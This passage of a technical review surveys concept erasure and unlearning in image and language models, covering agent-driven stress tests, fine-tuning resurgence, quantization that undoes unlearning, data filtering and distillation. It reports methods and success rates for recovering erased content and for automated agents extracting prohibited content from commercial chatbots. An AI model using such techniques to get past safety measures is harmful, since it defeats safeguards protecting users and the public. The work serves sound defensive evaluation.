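Checks on the image have a similar weakness to checks on wording. They need a threshold and some idea of what the concept looks like, and an image can show the concept without resembling the examples. GLoCE adds a small module to the image model for each target, with a gate that opens only when the image features activate it. On the three fixed suites, attacks against GLoCE succeeded 3.1% of the time. When an automated search had access to the model, attacks succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 4% for Text Encoder Alignment, which has no such gate. A tailored search looks for cases that the gate misses, while a fixed set of prompts mostly tests whether the gate recognises cases that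 someone else prepared.

So the argument as it stands doesn't apply to these methods, because whether they act no longer depends on the user's wording, but they still leak. Unlearning can avoid the argument too. VisualErase trains the unprompted prediction as well as the prompted one, and an edit of that kind acts on the image whatever the prompt says.

### Agents that look for failures

A fixed benchmark contains only the rewordings its creators thought of. Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents*, used language-model agents to look for new ones. One agent proposes a strategy based on summaries of earlier research, another criticises it, and a third writes code to carry it out. The results inform the next round. Each test ran for ten rounds of ten images.

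The target was Stable Diffusion 1.4 after erasure with ESD. The table gives the percentage of each approach's 100 images that showed the erased concept. For comparison, the researchers simply asked GPT-5 to write prompts that might recover the concept.

| Erased concept | GPT-5 prompts | Ring-A-Bell | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 56 | 76 | 80 |
| Bird | 8 | 92 | 92 |
| Dog | 52 | 90 | 60 |
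| Andy Warhol | 1 | 30 | 40 |
| Pablo Picasso | 0 | 4 | 25 |
| Van Gogh | 0 | 56 | 90 |
| Mickey Mouse | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Superman | 0 | 2 | 17 |
| Nudity | 7 | 84 | 67 |
| Violence | 2 | 54 | 20 |
| Average | 12.6 | 48.9 | 51.1 |

A tester who tried only the GPT-5 prompts would have concluded that Van Gogh's style was gone, but the agents recovered it in 90 of 100 images. The paper prints Ring-A-Bell's average as 45.9, but its own figures give 48.9, which reduces the agents' overall lead to about two points. The agents did better on artists and characters, where Ring-A-Bell mostly failed, and considerably worse on dogs, nudity and violence, so a developer would learn more by running both.

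The agents write their own code, so some of their strategies may change more than the wording. The percentages are therefore best read as results of a broad search for failures that includes rewording.

Xue and colleagues also compared erasure methods by the share of strategies that recovered the concept in at least one of ten images. The share was 68% for ESD and SPM, 57% for UCE and 34% for MACE. Training ESD for longer lowered its share to 39%. This measure is strict because even a rare leak has a fair chance of appearing in ten images. If each image has an independent 4% chance of showing the concept, about a third of strategies will count as successful, so MACE could be leaking only occasionally. Still, the agents found at least one failure for every combination of concept and method except Superman with MACE, and they found the first within four rounds on average.

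### Reworded questions to language models

In 2024, Thaker and several co-authors warned that popular unlearning benchmarks for language models overstated how well unlearning works, because small, harmless changes to the test questions could bring back supposedly unlearned information. There was already some evidence of this in the Harry Potter facts that came back in Russian.

Later tests with paraphrased questions had mixed results. GUARD-IT suppressed answers to paraphrased questions about invented authors about as well as answers to the originals. Nullify's suppression weakened under paraphrase but did not collapse. With Nullify, the model revealed slightly fewer answers to paraphrased questions than to plain ones, but the unmodified model's rate fell by half. Nullify's rate was therefore 26% of the unmodified model's with the plain wording and 46% with the paraphrases. Some of those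 answers may be lucky guesses, since even a retrained model gets a few right. After adjusting for the retrained model's score, the figures are 19% and 26%.

Raw leak percentages can mislead when questions are reworded. If a rewording makes a question harder for every model, fewer leaks may only mean that the modified model misunderstood it. The natural comparison is the unmodified model's score on the same wording. Tests of image models need the same baseline, such as how often the original model draws a cat from a new prompt.

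Training on varied wording can help. ULD closely matched a retrained model only when its assistant had learned paraphrases of the forget set. Similarly, STEREO and PARSE effectively suppress paraphrased requests after searching for inputs that recover the concept.

Methods that adjust logits may have an advantage here similar to that of checking the image. If two wordings of a question both lead to the answer "florist", lowering the probability of "florist" can block both. Multi-step questions may get around this. Suppose a model should forget that an author's mother was a florist, and a user asks whether the mother would have known how to arrange a bouquet. The answer is "yes", a word that no sensible method would suppress in general. A gate could catch the question if it named the author, but the user could identify the author by a book title instead. To block the answer, the method would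 then have to interfere with the intermediate fact, which never appears in the text.

Trained refusals, another form of suppression, also depend on wording. Xue and colleagues adapted their agents to ask three older commercial models about violent crime, non-violent crime and pornography, with 50 attempts for each combination of model and subject. The agents got prohibited content from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in 20% to 50% of attempts, from GPT-4o mini in 12% to 26%, and from Claude 3 Haiku in 4% to 8%. These rates depend partly on the tester. AutoDetect, an earlier automated tester, succeeded in 58% of attempts on violent crime with GPT-4o mini, far more than the agents, but got no prohibited content from Claude 3 Haiku on non-violent crime or pornography.

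## What lasts after release, further training or compression

GUARD-IT leaves the suppressed content in the weights, which is acceptable only if users never get access to them. Turani and colleagues designed it for models that run on a developer's own servers, where every request passes through the steering and users can't switch it off. If the developer publishes the weights, the steering becomes separate code that anyone who wants the suppressed content can leave out.

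Every downloaded copy of a model includes the developer's changes to the weights, but whoever downloads it can change the weights again. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, call this the defining challenge of safety for open models. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded. People often change a model for ordinary reasons, such as fine-tuning an image model to draw their own dog or compressing a language model to fit on a cheaper GPU. Suppression in a released model has to survive these ordinary changes before it is worth asking whether it can withstand determined attackers.

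### Concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that harmless fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept, which they call concept resurgence. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods, then fine-tuned each model, typically for 1,000 steps, on other images from the same domain. For example, after erasing 100 celebrities, they fine-tuned on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities. The table shows the percentage of images that contained the erased concept before and after fine-tuning.

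| Method | 100 celebrities | Iron Man | Three objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 → 69.3 | 0.0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
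| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

The first five methods fine-tune the weights, UCE computes its edit from a formula, and MACE combines the two. Further fine-tuning almost completely reversed several of the erasures made by fine-tuning but barely changed UCE's. Some entries are weak evidence about durability because the erasure had hardly worked before the further fine-tuning, as with SalUn on objects and UCE on unsafe content. The Iron Man figures are rough because they come from only five prompts.

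UCE's result is surprising because UCE did badly when Lu and colleagues searched for inputs that recover an erased object, but the two tests measure different things. UCE only redirects the target's name, and training on pictures of other celebrities doesn't push the model to undo that. ESD may instead train the model more broadly not to draw a face when a prompt contains a celebrity's name, and training on ten new named celebrities would work against that. This is only a guess, but it fits the finding that resurgence after ESD grew with the number of erased concepts, which didn't happen with the other six methods.

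A little fine-tuning can bring erased concepts back. After MACE had erased ten celebrities, 20 steps of fine-tuning were enough for some resurgence. Erased objects also appeared in response to prompts for other things. One fine-tuned model drew a car when prompted for an aeroplane, and this kind of mistake occurred with UCE, ESD, SDD and MACE in at least one of the object tests.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also analyse a simplified denoiser that predicts noise as Wx_t, where W is a single matrix. Suppose erasure has set W to zero along the directions C that represent the concept. They show that the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in C has a size of at least

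2√(1 − ā_t) · √γ

where γ measures how far the directions of the fine-tuning data overlap with C. Fine-tuning therefore changes weights that erasure had set to zero. This explains why an erasure is unstable, but it doesn't prove that the concept returns. If the new images contain nothing along C, the best denoiser treats whatever it finds there as noise and removes it, which also requires nonzero weights.

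#### Making an erasure last longer

Newer work tests smaller and less related changes. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased "gun" and then used three common fine-tuning methods to teach each model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. The next table gives attack success rates in percent. The last two columns show results for UnlearnDiffAtk, the automated input search from Lu and colleagues' tests.

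| Method | Before | After DreamBooth | After LoRA | After Custom Diffusion | Search, before | Search, after DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 51 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 36 | 48 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 14 | 10 | 10 | 48 |
| ResAlign | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 36 | 56 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 16 |

The increases are much smaller than those for celebrities, probably because a dog is less related to guns than one celebrity is to another. UCE again changes little on the basic test. The search results are more worrying, since teaching the model about a dog makes guns considerably easier to recover after four of the five methods.

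Li and colleagues' own method, SHACE, is based on the observation that fine-tuning changes some attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) much less than others. When someone fine-tunes an erased model, the outputs of these stable heads also stay closest to those of the original model. SHACE therefore freezes the 30 most stable heads during erasure, so the erasure can only change other weights.

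Freezing heads clearly helps, but choosing stable ones made a difference mainly in the input search. After DreamBooth, guns reappeared at a rate of 34% with no heads frozen, 6% with SHACE's stable heads, and 4% with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones. In the input search, the rate after DreamBooth was 16% for SHACE and 42% for random heads, though most of that gap existed before fine-tuning. The evidence that freezing some heads helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that stability explains the benefit.

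SHACE also offers no guarantee against deliberate retraining on the erased concept. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that such training quickly restored Van Gogh's style after most of the erasure methods it tested, although AdvUnlearn kept most of its suppression.

### Why rounding can undo unlearning

Compression can bring back forgotten material without any new training data. To save memory, developers often quantize a language model, which means rounding each weight to one of a few allowed values. In the simplest scheme, these values are multiples of a step size

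s = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

where max|w| is the largest weight in a group and N is the number of bits. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) gives an example in which the largest weight is 200. With 4 bits, the step is 25, and every weight from −12.5 up to 12.5 becomes zero. With 8 bits, the step is about 1.56.

Suppose unlearning changes a weight in that group from 30 to 31. At 4 bits, both values round to 25, so the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 29.7 and 31.3, so the change survives. A change can survive 4-bit rounding if the weight lies close to a rounding boundary, but few weights are close enough when the changes are small. Unlearning methods keep their changes small to protect the model's other abilities.

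*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that unlearning methods that protect the retain set left an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge in place, which rose to 83% after the model's weights were rounded to 4 bits. One version of NPO lowered the score for copying Harry Potter passages from 99.8 to 0.4, but 4-bit rounding raised it to 66.0. Rounding to 8 bits changed little. More elaborate 4-bit schemes didn't help, because they are designed to preserve the model's behavior on general text, not the effects of unlearning.

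#### Fewer weights, larger changes

To help unlearning survive rounding, Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, trained a low-rank adapter instead of all the weights. Because an adapter can do less damage to the rest of the model, they could use learning rates of at least 0.0001, which produce larger changes than the rates of 0.00001 or less in standard unlearning benchmarks. They then merged the adapter into the original weights before rounding.

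The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter books, before and after 4-bit rounding. GA is gradient ascent. GDR adds ordinary training on the retain set, and KLR penalises departures from the original model's predictions on that set.

| Method | Weights trained | Copying ↓ | Knowledge of the books ↓ | Retained knowledge ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
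| GA + GDR | All | 0.0 → 0.0 | 36.3 → 28.8 | 68.7 → 53.8 |
| GA + GDR | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.0 | 37.7 → 26.4 | 61.9 → 53.2 |
| GA + KLR | All | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| GA + KLR | Adapter | 0.0 → 0.1 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 62.2 → 50.3 |
| NPO + GDR | All | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO + GDR | Adapter | 22.7 → 20.3 | 36.6 → 36.6 | 59.7 → 58.1 |
| NPO + KLR | All | 51.4 → 38.7 | 31.2 → 26.0 | 60.3 → 48.5 |
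| NPO + KLR | Adapter | 16.8 → 17.0 | 26.5 → 24.3 | 41.8 → 42.0 |

The adapters made NPO much more stable under rounding, and GA + KLR with an adapter forgot nearly all the target material while keeping a reasonable amount of other knowledge. However, rounding didn't bring back forgotten material in the models with all weights trained either. Their scores fell, as the original model's did, which looks like general damage from compression. These results therefore support using adapters to limit that damage, while the evidence that rounding can restore forgotten material comes from the 2024 study. On BBC news articles, models with adapters usually kept more of the other knowledge after rounding but sometimes forgot less of the target material. With NPO + GDR, for example, the copying score after rounding was 37.8 with an adapter and 23.9 without one.

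*Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that existing unlearning methods changed a typical weight in Llama-3.1-8B by 47 to 828 times less than the smallest gap between levels in a common 4-bit format. When a method had removed a meaningful amount of knowledge, the model regained a few percentage points of accuracy on hazardous biology after rounding. Methods whose results were stable under rounding had often removed almost no knowledge.

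MANSU, Sadhu and colleagues' own method, finds the layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers, trains only those, and then enlarges any change smaller than a set minimum. Rounding the weights lowered the model's accuracy on the hazardous questions by a further 4 points. Sadhu and colleagues say the method guarantees by construction that the changes survive rounding, but the minimum equals the smallest gap between rounding levels, and the levels are unevenly spaced. A weight between two widely spaced levels could still round back to its old value.

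Steering avoids this problem because the operator can compute the vectors from the compressed model itself. GUARD-IT kept working after 4-bit and 8-bit rounding.

### Never teaching the subject

If edits to a finished model are fragile, a developer can instead leave the subject out of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology related to biological weapons, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a keyword list to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then decided which of those to remove. The stricter version used only the keywords and removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training.

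The filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much lower on the hazardous topics. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, while earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

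The filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training. Its main drawback is that it works only before training, so it can't help with a model that already exists. The experiment also used multiple-choice and similar questions as a stand-in for dangerous ability, and tested models well below the current frontier.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining together with a supplied passage. For a hosted model, this weakness can be useful, because a provider could give trusted researchers access to a database on the subject without training the model on that subject.

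### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation can provide some of this durability without filtering all the data. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with one small language model trained on English and Korean and another trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model.

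A third model, which started from random weights and learned from the same predictions, relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the difference in relearning speed must come from what remained in the original weights. This is unusually direct evidence that matching a retrained model's outputs isn't enough to remove a capability. The distilled version of Divergence Decoding may also be easy to reverse, because it starts from a copy of the original model.

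The practical recipe is to suppress a capability with an ordinary unlearning method and then distil the result into a fresh model. The unlearned model's outputs pass on the wanted abilities but little of the suppressed one. Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed UNDO, which only partly erases the old weights before distillation:

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

Here θ stands for the suppressed model's weights and N for random noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.20 plus a small random amount. A larger α removes more of the old model and slows relearning, but distillation then takes longer to repair the damage.

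At its strongest, UNDO matched the durability of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, which helps greatly when nobody can reliably sort the whole dataset. But these results come from small models on artificial tasks. On Gemma-2-2B, UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn but lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other robust methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues attribute UNDO's result partly to short distillation, which used data equal to only 0.015% of the original training set.

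The fresh model still learns from a teacher that trained on the forget set, so it could inherit capabilities the teacher gained from that data, such as better general reasoning. Distillation can therefore make suppression last without achieving removal.

### Running costs, withdrawn requests and long lists

The methods differ greatly in when the operator pays for them and how easily the operator can change course.

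| Method | Cost of setting up | Added cost per use | How to withdraw a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD-IT | 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one GPU | A gate and a small vector operation | Remove its stored vectors |
| ScaPre | 120 seconds for 50 concepts | None | Recompute the edit from the original weights |
| UNDO | 60–80% of retraining, at its strongest | None | Go back to a saved copy |
| Data filtering | A full training run, plus under 1% for the filter | None | Train on the missing data |

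For image models, steering can take more total time than editing the model after relatively few images. Concept Removal Guidance added 1.6 seconds to each image in Choi and colleagues' tests. At that rate, the time added over about 75 images would equal the time ScaPre needs to edit the model once, though the two teams may have used different hardware. An edit that takes thousands of seconds would save time only after proportionally more images.

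A developer who still holds the original weights can easily undo a removal, for example if an artist grants a licence or a court reverses an order. If the model has been released, the developer can publish a new version but can't update the copies people already have. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* points out that being able to restore a style easily by further training may be useful when a requirement changes. It also makes the erasure a poor safeguard. Filtering has the opposite problem, because knowledge that stays out through 10,000 steps of retraining is also hard for the developer to put back.

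Long lists of requests cause problems mainly when each edit builds on the last, as in Turani and colleagues' ten-round test. GUARD-IT avoids this by rebuilding its vectors from the full list each time. Similarly, the developer of an image model could keep the original weights and recompute one edit for the whole list. ScaPre is fast enough for this, but Deng and colleagues tested it on concepts erased together, so we don't yet know how well it would handle a list that changes every week. With data filtering, new requests would have to wait for the next full training run.
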